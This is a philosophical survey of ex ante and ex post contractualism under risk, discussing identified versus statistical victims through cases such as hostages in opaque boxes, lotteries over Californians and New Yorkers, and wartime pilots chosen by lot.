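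Frick could say that we should measure claims by what we would know after a reasonable inquiry. Then we would have to wipe the boxes clean, or at least decide as if we had. This gives a better answer, but it is hard to see why we would have a duty to inquire. No child has an ex ante claim in favour of the test. Only the doomed children would gain from it, and the ex ante view doesn't count their claims at full strength until we know who they are. The price of the test also becomes strangely important, because once it exceeds what we can justify spending, we go from saving all the children to letting 1,000 of them die.

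Steuwer rejects the limit. Contractualists ask whether we could justify an act to each person, not whether we can actually deliver the justification, and they already consider objections that nobody will ever raise. He says that once they have idealised that much, they have no good reason to stop idealising when we can't name someone. He also points out that Frick doesn't explain what identifying a person requires. If you could see a stranger's face through the glass but didn't know her name, it isn't clear whether she would count as identified, or why learning her name would strengthen her claim to live.

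### Deciding before the names come out

Kowalczyk's *People in Suitcases* (2022) shows what can happen if the decision-maker expects to learn who is who. A, B and C are each trapped in a suitcase. A runaway trolley is heading for two of them, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. You can stop the trolley by toppling the third suitcase onto the track, but this will kill the person inside.

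If you don't know who is where, pushing lowers everyone's risk of death from two thirds to one third. But if you know that A is on the footbridge, many people think it would be wrong to kill A to save B and C. Kowalczyk uses the term ex-ante deontology for the view that pushing is permissible in the first case but wrong in the second. Unlike Frick's view, it includes a rule against killing one person to save others, but the verdicts of both views change in the same way once you know who is where.

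Suppose you have to start pushing at noon and keep going until the trolley arrives, and everyone will peek out of their suitcases by one o'clock. At noon, pushing is in everyone's interest, so you start. At one, you see that A is on the footbridge, so you stop. The trolley kills B and C, as it would have anyway, and A is mildly traumatised by the narrow escape. If you had never started, A would have been better off and the others no worse off.

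A more sophisticated agent would foresee this and not start. But in Kowalczyk's second case, such an agent can push at noon or wait until one. Pushing at noon mildly traumatises the two survivors, who hear the victim screaming for an extra hour. She knows that if she waits, she will see who is on the footbridge and won't push. So she pushes at noon for everybody's sake, although pushing at one would kill the same person and spare the survivors the trauma.

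A variant of the hostage case puts Frick in the same position. Suppose the villain will wipe the boxes clean at one o'clock and then ask you where to shoot. At noon, he offers to shoot at the last box immediately, provided he may also break a finger of each survivor, a loss of 0.05. If you wait, you will see who is in the last box and spare her, so each hostage's expected loss is 0.48. If you accept, it is only 0.43. The ex ante view tells you to accept the offer, broken fingers included, to avoid finding out whom you are killing.

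This is a strong objection to changing the verdict when we learn people's identities, but it doesn't settle which verdict to keep. Rüger would spare the person in the last box whether or not we can see her. Kowalczyk argues instead that we should push in both versions, and accepts that this leads towards consequentialism.

Perhaps knowing who people are does matter in some other way. People are more eager to help identified individuals than unidentified ones, and Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, notes that this influences decisions about vaccination and healthcare. Rüger doubts that it has any moral relevance. Caspar Hare thinks that once we know enough about the details of people's lives, our reasons for and against sacrificing one of them become impossible to rank. So he would require pushing when the suitcases are opaque but allow either choice when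 they are transparent. Kieran Setiya objects that it wouldn't matter if the people were perfect duplicates, or strangers we knew nothing about. Setiya seems right, since Zeta's objection to being shot doesn't depend on the details of Zeta's life. As Kowalczyk points out, Hare's view also permits you to start pushing at noon and stop at one, which causes the same pointless trauma.

### Deborah, Eric and their diseases

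The figures for the opaque boxes depend on our referring to the hostages by name. Zeta has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the last box, but the hostage in the last box is certain to be there, and Zeta may be that hostage. Mahtani raised this problem for ex ante Pareto.

She traces it to Gottlob Frege's puzzle about belief. The ancient Greeks called Venus "Hesperus" when they saw it in the evening and "Phosphorus" when they saw it in the morning. Someone who didn't know these were the same planet could rationally be confident that Hesperus was in front of her and doubt that Phosphorus was. So what we believe about a thing can depend on how we refer to it, and so can probabilities based on our beliefs and any expected utility we calculate from those probabilities.

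Steuwer gives a medical version. A doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease x and the other has disease y, but the doctor doesn't know which has which. Suppose, using figures from a similar case of Mahtani's, that a strong treatment would restore the patient with disease x to 10 and leave the other at 0, while a mild treatment would leave both at 4.

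| Expected utility for | Strong treatment | Mild treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Deborah | 5 | 4 |
| Eric | 5 | 4 |
| The patient with disease x | 10 | 4 |
| The patient with disease y | 0 | 4 |

The strong treatment is better for both patients if we identify them by name, but better for one and worse for the other if we identify them by disease. Steuwer thinks the doctor should go by the diseases, because she knows that the strong treatment will benefit one patient and leave the other worse off, and she shouldn't deceive herself about that. In his view, we learn nothing morally important about a patient's predicament from knowing her name and tastes.

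Describing patients by their diseases can still give us prospects rather than outcomes, though an ex ante theorist might suspect otherwise. Suppose the strong treatment works against disease x only nine times out of ten. "The patient with disease x" then has an expected utility of 9, and "Deborah" has 4.5. Neither figure is an outcome, and the strong treatment is still better for both patients when they are described by name and worse for one of them when they are described by disease. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* makes the same point about Mahtani's own case.

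The problem affects ex ante claims as well as ex ante Pareto, though it doesn't always change the result. In the doctor's case, the patient with disease x would lose 6 from the mild treatment and the patient with disease y would lose 4 from the strong one, so comparing claims favours the strong treatment however we describe the patients. The result does change with the opaque boxes, where the strongest claim against shooting at the last box is 0.38 if we use names and 10 if we use positions in the row.

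### One description or every description

To fix the principle, *Frege's Puzzle* considers sets of descriptions where the decision-maker knows that each description picks out exactly one person and that nobody is left out. The subvaluationist reading requires a policy to be better for everyone under at least one such set, while the supervaluationist reading requires it to be better for everyone under all of them.

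The clear boxes show how the subvaluationist reading turns into utilitarianism. Suppose someone has rolled a 26-sided die marked with the hostages' initials, and you haven't seen the result. Call one hostage "the person whose letter came up", the next in the row "the person one place after her", and so on, going back to Ann after Zeta. Although you can see Zeta in the last box, each of these descriptions has a 1 in 26 chance of picking her out. The expected loss under each description is therefore 0.38 if the villain shoots at the last box and 0.48 if he shoots at the others, so on this reading killing Zeta is "better for everyone".

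The same trick works for almost any policy with a higher total, because we are nearly always ignorant of something that we can use in place of the die. The trick spreads each policy's total evenly over the descriptions, so the policy with the higher total is better under every description. Anyone who wants to avoid aggregation therefore has to reject this reading.

Mahtani argues that even if such descriptions are contrived, we can't rule them out on that ground, because the people they pick out are real. We could give "the person whose letter came up" a proper name. Someone who had seen the die could show us her photograph and tell us about her childhood, until we knew more about her under that description than under "Zeta". We also can't just use whichever descriptions we know most about, because learning some frivolous fact could then change what we ought to do. We would need a further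 moral judgment to pick out the morally relevant descriptions, and Mahtani thinks ex ante Pareto would lose its appeal if it depended on one.

On the remaining reading, the supervaluationist one, shooting at the last box when the boxes are opaque is worse for "the hostage in the last box", so ex ante Pareto no longer supports doing it. Likewise, the vaccine with lost test results is worse than Vaccine 1 for "the youngest child with the fatal genotype". Ex ante Pareto therefore supports neither of the verdicts Rüger finds so objectionable.

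Read this way, the principle supports very little. Suppose Ann is the only child with the virus, and Ben is healthy and will stay at 10 either way. Vaccine 2 gives Ann an expected utility of 9.99, and Vaccine 1 gives her 8. But under the description "Ben if Vaccine 2 would work for Ann, and otherwise Ann", the expected utility is 9.99 with Vaccine 2 and 9.998 with Vaccine 1. So, merely because Ben exists, the principle doesn't favour Vaccine 2, even though it is better for Ann. Mahtani discusses a case with this structure and thinks it removes a standard objection to egalitarians, that they sometimes reject what is best for the only person affected. It could equally be an objection to her reading, since Ben has nothing at stake. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, also disputes her appeal to supervaluation.

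Kowalczyk is less worried by the puzzle. He notes that logicians have studied a similar one about knowledge, and he expects a similar solution to work. He also suggests that a version of ex ante Pareto based on objective probabilities would avoid it. Steuwer's use of objective chances has a similar effect, because he considers only descriptions whose reference is already settled when we act. The reference of "the hostage in the last box" is already settled, so we should spare that hostage. If Vaccine 2 works by a truly chancy process, the reference of the description involving Ann and Ben is not yet settled, so we can give Ann the vaccine that is better for her.

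## One man's leg against one unknown person's life

Rüger's hostages all share the same danger, and so do the children in Frick's Vaccine 2, so nobody outside the group at risk has anything to lose. Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, brings in an outsider. A comet is carrying a pathogen towards the American Midwest and will kill millions of people unless the government stops it. One way of stopping it has a side effect in Florida that will cost Bob Johnson of Boca Raton a leg, because he can't get away in time. The other way puts the forty million residents of California at risk. Otsuka varies the kind of risk they face, and Steuwer, who retells the sequence, adds the last case:

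- **Dust:** A cloud of dust drifts over California and kills exactly one person, who has a genetic predisposition that makes the dust lethal. Nobody knows who has it.
- **Wheel:** A gigantic roulette wheel in the sky spins indeterministically and drops one ball, which kills exactly one Californian.
- **Guns:** An automated weapons system shoots down the comet but also points a gun at every Californian. Each gun has a one in forty million chance of firing, whatever the other guns do.
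- **Gas:** A gas drifts to California, where it will almost certainly do no harm. But there is a one in forty million chance that it will react with another substance and kill everyone in the state.

If, as in Jeb's case, a death is a loss of 1,000 and a lost limb is a loss of 100, Bob's claim is 100 throughout. The table shows the competing claims.

| Case | Expected deaths | Chance that at least one person dies | Ex ante claim of each Californian, by name | Strongest ex post claim |
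|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 1 | 1 | 0.000025 | 1,000 |
| Wheel | 1 | 1 | 0.000025 | 1,000 |
| Guns | 1 | about 0.63 | 0.000025 | about 632 |
| Gas | 1 | 1 in 40 million | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |

Someone who measures claims as Frick does, by what we know about each named person, will save Bob's leg in all four cases. In Dust and Wheel, this means letting one person die so that another can keep a leg. The verdict follows from comparing people's claims one at a time. It doesn't follow from ex ante Pareto, because Bob and the Californians want different things.

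### Discounting by the chance that someone dies

Otsuka thinks we should discount a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, not by the chance that any particular person will. In Dust and Wheel someone in California is certain to die if California is harmed, so on his view the complaint against harming California is a complaint against certain death, and Bob should lose his leg.

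Otsuka denies that this involves adding up forty million tiny complaints, a method that would also let the football viewers' combined complaints outweigh Jones's in the transmitter room. He argues, much as Rüger does about the coin flip, that one real person will suffer the whole harm. We see forty million small risks only because we don't know which Californian has the predisposition.

Steuwer agrees about Dust, because the victim there is already a definite person. In Wheel, nothing has yet determined whom the ball will hit, so he would save Bob's leg.

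He illustrates the difference with speeches that the US president might give after deciding. The president could apologise by name to Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, who is going to die. In Dust, the president could instead apologise to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", which omits Charlotte's name but still addresses only her. In Wheel, the president could only apologise to whoever turns out to die. Steuwer thinks this apology fails to justify the decision to any separate person, because at that point the words refer to different people in different possible futures.

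If the government harms Bob, the wheel never spins, so there will never be an answer if Bob asks for whose sake he lost his leg. Otsuka accepts that there may be no fact about who would have died, but he denies that this weakens the case for preventing the greater harm. He seems right that one can have a reason to prevent a death even if there is no fact about whose death it would have been. It is less clear whether this reason can be a claim, because a claim has to belong to somebody.

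Francis makes this point with a lottery, and the argument also applies to Wheel. Imagine that Bill is alone under the wheel and that the ball would land harmlessly anywhere else. His risk is one in forty million, and his claim is weak. If it were strong, we could hardly drive someone with a broken finger to hospital, since that also puts pedestrians at a small risk. Now suppose the other Californians are under the wheel too. Bill's risk stays the same, so his claim should still be weak, unless other people's danger can strengthen it. The same is true of everyone else in the state. So no Californian has a strong claim, and there is nobody else who could have it.

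Otsuka could reply that someone has the strong claim but it isn't settled who. Francis answers that this can't be so if it is already settled, for each Californian, that her claim is weak.

An ex post theorist must therefore deny that Bill's claim has to stay the same when the others join him. She can point out that a death is now certain, which was not true when he was alone. That is surely a reason to choose Florida, but she has to explain why it counts as Bill's reason, or as anyone else's in particular.

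Steuwer also argues that the victim in Wheel would have had to accept her risk if the decision had been hers. Suppose a Californian could escape a one in forty million chance of death only by letting Bob lose his leg. She would have to accept that risk, even though people are normally allowed to give their own interests extra weight. So she can't complain when the government, which must not favour her, accepts the same risk on her behalf. This is a good answer to each Californian who objects only to her own risk. But the government is deciding for all forty million of them, and it knows that one of them will die.

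### When the number of deaths is uncertain

In Guns, nobody knows how many people will die. The chance that none of the forty million guns will fire is about 37 percent. There is a 63 percent chance of at least one death, a 26 percent chance of at least two and an 8 percent chance of at least three.

Steuwer's Ex Post Discounting ranks people from worst off to best off in each outcome and uses these figures to calculate a claim for each rank. If N is the number of deaths, the k-th worst-off Californian has a claim of 1,000 × P(N ≥ k). The worst-off Californian's claim is about 632, the second worst-off's is about 264, and the third's is about 80.

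If only the strongest claim counts, the risk in Guns is easier to justify than the risk in Wheel. Bob's leg, a loss of 100, is too small to show the difference, since it is less than both the 632 in Guns and the 1,000 in Wheel. But if Bob's injury were a loss of 700, we would have to let him suffer it to stop the wheel but not to stop the guns, although we should expect one death from each.

Victor Tadros would welcome some difference of this kind. He thinks we have a special reason to avoid options that are certain to harm someone. So in his example, described earlier, he prefers the option that will kill either two people or nobody to the one that is certain to kill one person. He argues that two deaths are not twice as hard to justify as one, because the two people are separate and neither suffers a double loss.

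Steuwer replies that respect for separate persons supports the opposite conclusion. A woman who dies alongside a stranger loses as much as if she had died alone. If her death counts for less because the stranger also died, we have stopped considering her loss by itself. He seems right. Tadros's preference is still understandable, since many people would be glad of a 25 percent chance that nobody dies, but it comes with an equal chance that two people die.

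Steuwer therefore thinks an ex post theorist should want another principle, which he calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. It requires us to treat two cases alike if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the possible losses are spread across outcomes. Wheel and Guns meet this condition. Otsuka similarly argues for preventing the greatest expected harm even if we don't know who the victims will be or how many there will be.

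We can respect the principle in Guns by counting every position in the ranking. The probabilities that at least one person dies, that at least two die, and so on always add up to the expected number of deaths:

Σₖ P(N ≥ k) = E(N)

The claims in Guns therefore add up to 1,000, the same as in Wheel. Adding them is a fairly mild kind of aggregation, which a partial aggregationist can accept, because the three largest claims make up more than 97 percent of the total and even the third is nearly as strong as Bob's.

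### The problem with Gas

Gas is different, because everyone in California will share the same fate. The probability that at least k people die is one in forty million for every k up to forty million. Every position in the ranking therefore has the same tiny claim. This gives Steuwer his main result against the ex post view:

1. In Wheel, the worst-off Californian's claim is 1,000 and Bob's is 100, so Bob should lose his leg.
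2. Wheel and Gas have the same expected loss and differ only in how it is spread over the outcomes, so by Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, Bob should lose his leg in Gas too.
3. By Ex Post Discounting, no Californian's claim in Gas is greater than 0.000025.
4. Claims this small can outweigh Bob's only if we add millions of them together.
5. A theory that refuses to let many trivial claims outweigh a serious one can't add them.

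So the theorist can't keep both principles along with her verdict in Wheel and her opposition to aggregation. Steuwer thinks she should allow the gas and give up equal treatment.

That has two drawbacks. She has to give more weight to the risk of a first victim than to the risk of further ones, which is what seemed wrong with Tadros's view. She also has to let a statistical victim die in Gas when she would have saved an identified one. Ex post theorists usually accuse the ex ante view of neglecting statistical victims, but now the two views seem to differ only in how much they neglect them.

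It isn't obvious which principle Otsuka would give up. Discounting by the chance that someone dies makes the complaint against the gas negligible, but the expected harm is as great as in Wheel. Francis suggests that Otsuka might go by the expected number of victims, but notes that none of Otsuka's cases involves only a small probability that anyone will be harmed.

The ex ante view avoids this inconsistency. Each Californian faces the same risk in Wheel, Guns and Gas, so the view treats the three cases alike and allows them all, including the one in which somebody is certain to die.

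### Attempts to keep both principles

A reviewer suggested to Steuwer that we could multiply a person's claim by the number of people who will be equally affected. In Gas, 0.000025 multiplied by forty million is 1,000, which is more than Bob's 100. But this multiplication is a form of aggregation, and we could apply it to the football viewers too. If each viewer loses 1 and Jones's shocks are a loss of 100,000, a viewer would have a stronger claim than Jones whenever the audience exceeded 100,000.

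A more promising idea is that the claims in Gas are small only because death is very unlikely. Each Californian has her life at stake, while a viewer who misses a football match faces only some annoyance. So perhaps a slight risk of death can count against the loss of a leg, even though a missed match can't count against torture.

Steuwer has three objections to this. One is that an ex ante theorist can adopt the same idea, add up the Californians' risks in Wheel, and save the unknown victim there. We then no longer need the ex post view to get that result.

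He next objects that the idea still treats statistical and identified victims differently. Suppose missing fifteen minutes of football is exactly as bad for a person as a one in forty million risk of death. It would be strange to protect one person from this risk instead of letting a million people see the match, so viewers' combined losses must be able to outweigh risks of death. But then fifty million viewers should outweigh forty million people who each face the risk, even though one of those people is expected to die. If one identified person would die instead, we would have to save her however many viewers there were.

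Steuwer's last objection adapts a case from Frances Kamm, in which we can save either of two people but not both, and saving the second would also cure somebody's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat shouldn't decide who lives. But if tiny risks of death always count, we would have to choose the person we can save without calling an ambulance, just because ambulances occasionally run people over. This objection seems weaker than the others, because some people would think a small risk to a bystander is a good tie-breaker even if a sore throat is not.

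Another possible repair changes the order of the steps. Francis describes a view on which we compare people's losses within each possible outcome, discard those that are too small compared with the strongest competing loss, and only then multiply by the probabilities. In the one outcome of Gas in which the gas is toxic, the competing losses are forty million deaths and one leg. The deaths plainly count, and multiplying them by the probability of that outcome gives 1,000 expected deaths. The total is the same in Wheel and Guns, so the view treats equal statistical losses alike. It also implies that we should save Jones, since a viewer's loss is trivial compared with his.

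But on this view, we must save Jones only if his suffering is practically certain. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the current will stop by itself the moment we have to decide. In that outcome nobody has anything serious at stake, so the viewers' losses count. Discounted by probability, the losses of ten million viewers would total 100,000, compared with 99,000 for Jones, and we would have to leave him on the floor with a 99 percent chance of agony. Francis finds the view very implausible for a similar reason and doesn't know of anyone who holds it.

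The remaining option is to argue that contractualists should never have wanted a principle of equal treatment. Zameska argues this using the earlier choice between firing a revolver at a person and destroying a box that may be empty. If we should spare the person we know to exist, cases with the same expected loss can differ morally.

This doesn't explain why Gas should differ from Wheel. All forty million Californians exist in both cases, and we know it. Zameska's priority also has an awkward implication. Suppose there is a one in six chance that the box contains a hundred people. Destroying it would cause about seventeen deaths on average, compared with one sixth of a death from firing the revolver, but the view still seems to recommend destroying the box. Zameska replies that this is a familiar result of refusing to aggregate, and that the equal treatment principle wouldn't prevent it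 because the expected losses are no longer equal. Both points are correct, but they give non-contractualists little reason to accept contractualism.

So none of these repairs gives the ex post theorist everything she wants. She can reasonably allow the gas, but then she should accept that she, too, sometimes prefers one man's leg to an expected life.

### Ten balls, and eight hundred New Yorkers

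The ex ante view is harder to defend when the number of victims grows. Steuwer imagines that the wheel drops ten balls, which kill ten different people. Each Californian's risk is now one in four million, and her claim is 0.00025. Bob's claim is still 100, so on Steuwer's view the government should save his leg and let ten people die.

Steuwer admits that many people will find this hard to accept, but he thinks that rejecting it leads to circular preferences. If a disease would leave every Californian limping for two months, most people would approve of a vaccine that prevented it but had a one in four million chance of killing each person. About ten people would die, so they prefer ten such deaths to the limps. If they would also sacrifice Bob's leg to stop the ten balls, they prefer Bob's injury to ten such deaths. Yet a non-aggregative theorist thinks we should let everyone limp for two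 months rather than take Bob's leg, which completes the circle. Steuwer breaks it by allowing the ten balls to fall.

One could also try to break the circle by arguing that the vaccine is in everyone's interest, while the balls don't benefit the people they endanger. Walen's distinction between cases with and without conflicting claims suggests this answer. Steuwer replies that the vaccine would still be permissible if a few people were known not to benefit from it. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that the same holds when forty million people get nothing.

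Francis also gives the circle little weight, because partial aggregation leads to circular preferences even without risk. Someone who already accepts those preferences has little reason to let ten people die to avoid another circle.

Steuwer also objects to describing the choice as ten lives against a leg. He thinks this assumes that the results of a risk are what matter, and that we should instead describe the choice as sparing very many people a very small risk. Francis answers that both descriptions are accurate, because each person's risk is small and people will die.

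Francis makes the objection harder to resist by replacing the leg with a life and raising the number of victims. An indeterministic lottery will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save all 800, or we can save Ted, a Californian who is otherwise certain to die. If a claim to be saved from certain death has a strength of 1,000, then Ted's claim is 1,000 and each New Yorker's is 0.1, because her risk of death is one in ten thousand. On the ex ante view, we should save Ted. A partial aggregationist who measures claims ex ante will usually agree, because a claim of 0.1 is too weak to count against one of 1,000.

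In a more extreme version, a quintillion people live in the Andromeda galaxy, and a lottery will kill a trillion of them. Each person has a one in a million risk of death, which gives them a claim of 0.001. Ted would lose only his left hand this time, but by the same reasoning we should save his hand rather than the trillion people. Francis thinks this refutes the ex ante view.

The problem doesn't depend on the exotic setting. Suppose the lottery selects 800 people to die from a group of 1,600. Each person now has an even chance of dying and a claim of 500, which is surely strong enough to count against Ted's 1,000. A partial aggregationist can add up these claims and save the 800. But if we enter millions more people in the lottery without changing the number who die, each claim shrinks until it is too weak to count against Ted's, and we have to save Ted. It is hard to believe that 800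 lives matter less because more people were at risk.

Steuwer can sometimes favour statistical victims. In a case he adapts from Caspar Hare, you can go north and save one person for certain, or go south and toss a coin that decides which of two other people you save. Each southerner's complaint against your going north is half as strong as the northerner's complaint against your going south. If the southerners' complaints can be added together, the two sides are equal, and the southerners can also complain that going north would distribute the chances more unequally. Steuwer thinks this extra complaint makes the case for going south stronger. But the argument works only because each southerner has an even chance of being saved. It doesn't help a New Yorker with a one in ten thousand risk, because her complaint is too much weaker than Ted's.

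He also allows that a large enough number of statistical victims could override what we owe to each person, just as many people think we may violate someone's rights to prevent a catastrophe. If so, perhaps his view allows us to save the New Yorkers after all. But such exceptions are usually for disasters, and saving 800 people instead of one hardly seems like an exception.

Steuwer asks what each Californian would have to risk for Bob, but Lazar (2018), in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, thinks that duties to help can also depend on how many people need help. Someone may not have to give up a leg to save one stranger's life, but he might have to if it would save enough people. If Bob would have to give up his leg to stop a wheel that was going to drop a thousand balls, it is hard to see how he could object if the government stopped it and he lost his leg as a result.

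### Whether other moral reasons can save the 800

Frick knows about this problem and doesn't think we should save Ted. He replies that comparing claims is only one part of morality. Claims give us what he calls reasons of equity, which usually favour identified people. But we also have reasons to make people better off, whoever they turn out to be, and when 800 lives are at stake, these reasons can outweigh Ted's claim. Frick can therefore admit that no New Yorker has a complaint as strong as Ted's and still hold that we should save the New Yorkers.

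This pluralism gives the right verdict, but as Francis reports, Lazar has pointed out that we can't simply add up the reasons to make people better off. If we did, we would sometimes have to prevent headaches instead of a death. Giving claims of equity extra weight wouldn't solve this. Suppose a headache is a loss of 0.001, and Ted's claim of equity adds some fixed amount to the 1,000 he stands to lose. For the 800 New Yorkers, with their total of 800,000, to outweigh Ted, this amount must be less than 799,000. But then 800 million headaches would also outweigh Ted's life. And if we made the weight of equity unlimited to rule out the headaches, no number of New Yorkers could outweigh Ted.

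Frick recognises that reasons of well-being must be restricted so that we can add up deaths, but not headaches, when another death is at stake. Francis thinks this brings back the original problem, because partial aggregationists were already looking for a rule that tells us when harms can be added up, in risky choices as well as certain ones. If Frick has such a rule, he doesn't seem to need reasons of equity to decide these cases, and if he doesn't have one, pluralism hasn't solved the problem.

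The first half of this criticism is a little hasty, because reasons of equity might still matter when the numbers are close. Suppose we can save either Ted or one New Yorker whom the lottery will select. Some people think Ted should have priority, since he is doomed while each New Yorker has an excellent chance of being fine, and Francis allows that this may have some moral significance. A pluralist can say that equity favours Ted against one statistical victim, or even two, but that well-being outweighs equity at some higher number. She must still say roughly what that number is, but so must anyone who gives identified people limited priority.

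Even so, this is a much smaller role than the ex ante view seemed to have. In the vaccine case, Frick relied on each child's prospects to explain why a policy that would kill about 1,000 children was right. If prospects decide only close cases between identified and statistical victims, choices like Ted's depend mostly on other considerations.

Lazar contrasts pluralism with his own principle, on which we satisfy people's claims first and consider overall well-being only to break ties. This avoids weighing equity against well-being, but it helps the New Yorkers only if their small risks can ground claims that compete with Ted's. Lazar thinks an acceptable theory should allow this. He requires, among other things, that many low risks can outweigh a higher one when the harms are comparable. For example, if more than five million people each have a one in ten million risk of death, their risks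 can together outweigh one other person's even chance of dying. Eight million risks of one in ten thousand would then outweigh Ted's certain death. Francis also wants to count small risks of death directly, as part of the New Yorkers' own claims.

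## Pilots chosen by lot for certain death

Steuwer would let the roulette wheel spin over California because nobody under it is certain to die. He supports this with a story from the Second World War, which the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport told in *Strategy and Conscience*. At an Allied air base in the South Pacific, a pilot had only a one in four chance of surviving his allotted missions. Under a plan that nobody adopted, half the pilots, chosen by lot, would have flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the rest would have been safe. Rapoport presented the story as true but couldn't vouch for it, though the example works even if the story is false.

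Suppose there are 100 pilots.

| | Ordinary missions | One-way missions |
|---|---|---|
| Each pilot's chance of survival before the draw | 25% | 50% |
| Expected deaths | 75 | 50 |
| Chance of survival after the draw for a pilot who loses it | 25% | 0% |
| Chance of survival after the draw for a pilot who wins it | 25% | 100% |

Before the draw, the plan doubles every pilot's chance of survival, so ex ante Pareto favours it. It should also save 25 lives. But after the draw, 50 men have no chance of survival, and their commanders know who they are. The philosopher Jonathan Glover attributes the refusal to horror at certain death. Steuwer thinks the refusal was right and that the best explanation is a moral objection to dooming people.

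### Judging a policy one step at a time

Frick has to deal with the same structure in Scanlon's rule about medical experiments. Suppose a lottery picks 100 people out of a million, doctors perform fatal experiments on them, and everyone else gets better medicine. If death is a loss of 1,000 and the medicine is a gain of 1, each person can expect to gain about 0.9, so nobody has an ex ante claim against the rule.

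Frick's answer is the Decomposition Test. As Suikkanen explains it, a policy that involves several voluntary acts is acceptable only if each act is justifiable to each person at the time of that act. This policy fails because, although holding the lottery is justifiable to everyone, experimenting on the people it picks is not. By then, each of them has a claim of 1,000 against the experiments, and nobody else would lose more than 1 if the doctors stopped.

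Frick's Vaccine 2 passes the same test. Once the children have been vaccinated, nobody has to do anything further to the unlucky ones for the policy to succeed. If a doctor later finds a remedy for a dying child, she has a full-strength claim to it, whatever her prospects were when she got the vaccine.

If the test is correct, ex ante Pareto can't hold for whole policies, because the experiments it rules out improve everybody's prospects. Frick could restrict the principle to single acts, but then its implications would depend on what counts as a single act. Suppose a doctor could press a button to start a machine that picks the 100 people and experiments on them without further help. Pressing the button is in everyone's interest, and no later act needs justifying. Frick could say that the doctor still has to decide whether to leave the machine running. But if it has no off switch, he must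 either allow its use or find another objection, such as that it uses people as mere means. It would be odd if the experiments were wrong when done by hand but acceptable when automated.

Frick's argument also resembles the one about Adam and Bill. Before the lottery, we know that we ought not to go ahead with the experiments whichever names come up, so Frick concludes that we ought not to adopt the policy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve use much the same reasoning to conclude that Teresa should reject the risky medicine. Frick can accept his own argument and reject theirs because the doctors have to act again after the lottery, while Teresa has nothing left to do. But his position makes a victim's protection depend on whether harming her takes another human decision.

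### What the losing pilots can say

Steuwer needs the Decomposition Test too. If the draw is truly random, no pilot is doomed beforehand, and the plan lowers everyone's objective risk of death from 75 to 50 percent. He argues that the plan goes wrong after the draw, when the commanders send particular men to certain death.

The test may not forbid this. After the draw, the commanders could still go back to ordinary missions. If death is a loss of 1,000, a pilot who lost the draw has a claim of 250 against the one-way mission, because it takes away his 25 percent chance of survival. A pilot who won the draw has a claim of 750 against going back, because he would exchange safety for a 75 percent risk of death. Comparing these claims favours the one-way missions even after the names are known.

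Steuwer instead compares the losers' 100 percent risk with the 75 percent risk that everyone runs on ordinary missions. This comparison leaves out how much the winners stand to lose. It also doesn't fit his own example of going north or south to save people, where he measures the southerners' complaints by the chance of survival that going north would take from them.

He could give extra weight to the losers' claims because their prospects are much worse, but those claims would have to count for more than three times as much as the winners'. Or he could add a complaint about unfairness, since the plan gives some men every chance of survival and others none, but that complaint would have to count for more than 500, or half a life. Either answer might be right, but a general objection to certain harm doesn't establish either figure.

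Different odds would make a better example. Suppose 60 percent of pilots survived ordinary missions, and a one-way plan would send only 30 of the 100 to certain death. The plan would still improve every pilot's chance of survival before the draw, from 60 to 70 percent. After the draw, a loser would have a claim of 600 against going ahead, and a winner would have a claim of 400 against going back to ordinary missions. Here the Decomposition Test does forbid a plan that every pilot had reason to want before the draw.

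Nir Eyal explains our reaction to Rapoport's story differently. He suggests that the plan is objectionable because the commanders would be killing their own pilots, whereas on ordinary missions the enemy kills them. Steuwer replies with a variation in which saboteurs have left some planes short of fuel and the commanders can call them back. He thinks the commanders would still be wrong to let these planes fly on, even though they wouldn't be killing the pilots. This reply is persuasive only if the pilots who return have to go on ordinary missions. If they would be safe, we already have an obvious reason to call them back.

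Steuwer also mentions the story that Churchill knew about the German raid on Coventry in advance and let it happen to protect military secrets. Historians have debunked it, but people who believed it thought it reflected very badly on him, even if his choice would have saved more lives elsewhere. Steuwer explains this reaction by saying that the victims in Coventry were doomed, while those elsewhere would only have been unlucky. But most people in Coventry survived the raid, so the story is at least as much about abandoning a known place as about sending anyone to certain death.

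### Before or after the draw

A pilot spared by the draw may well ask why the pilots' situation after it should matter more than their situation before it. Everyone had reason to support the plan, and the pilots who lost had the same chance of being spared as he did. If one of them now refuses to fly, he has taken his chance of benefiting from the plan and left the others to bear the burden.

The loser can answer that the order is given to him, not to a typical pilot, and that it will kill him. This is a good reason to require a justification at the time of the order, but it doesn't show that the earlier agreement is irrelevant. If every pilot had actually agreed to the draw, understanding what it meant, the commander could appeal to that agreement when answering the losers, which the doctors couldn't do with people picked for experiments without being asked.

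People do reverse their choices in the way the Decomposition Test requires, though this doesn't show that they are right to. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment on the conflict between equal opportunities and equal outcomes. The most common pattern was to choose the ex ante fair option before the uncertainty was resolved and switch to the ex post fair option afterwards. One explanation the paper considers is that people are inconsistent over time. Another is that they don't judge options only by their consequences, in which case switching needn't be inconsistent.

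Timing alone doesn't settle the matter, because the pilots might not learn the result of the draw. In another of Steuwer's variations, all the pilots board planes, and neither they nor their commanders know which planes carry the heavy bomb loads. A pilot who finds at the first target that his plane is empty flies to another base. The others discover their bomb loads too late, when they don't have enough fuel to return.

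At take-off, each pilot faces a 50 percent epistemic risk of death, which is lower than on ordinary missions. Frick's view can therefore permit the order to fly, and the Decomposition Test doesn't rule it out, because nobody can save the doomed pilots once they have been identified. Steuwer thinks an ex post view would permit it too, since fewer pilots are expected to die. He finds the order just as objectionable as the original plan, and he thinks only his own view explains why.

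### Discounting for chance but not for ignorance

Steuwer's objective ex ante contractualism considers all the outcomes an act might have, which share the same past up to the moment of the act. A description of a person counts only if this shared past settles whom it refers to, so that it picks out the same person in every outcome. Steuwer calls such a description a rigid designator. "The pilot of the heaviest plane" is one, even if nobody has weighed the planes, but "the first pilot whom the enemy will shoot down" is not, because who that is depends on the outcome. We then use the descriptions that reveal people's objective chances of harm, and discount their claims by those chances alone.

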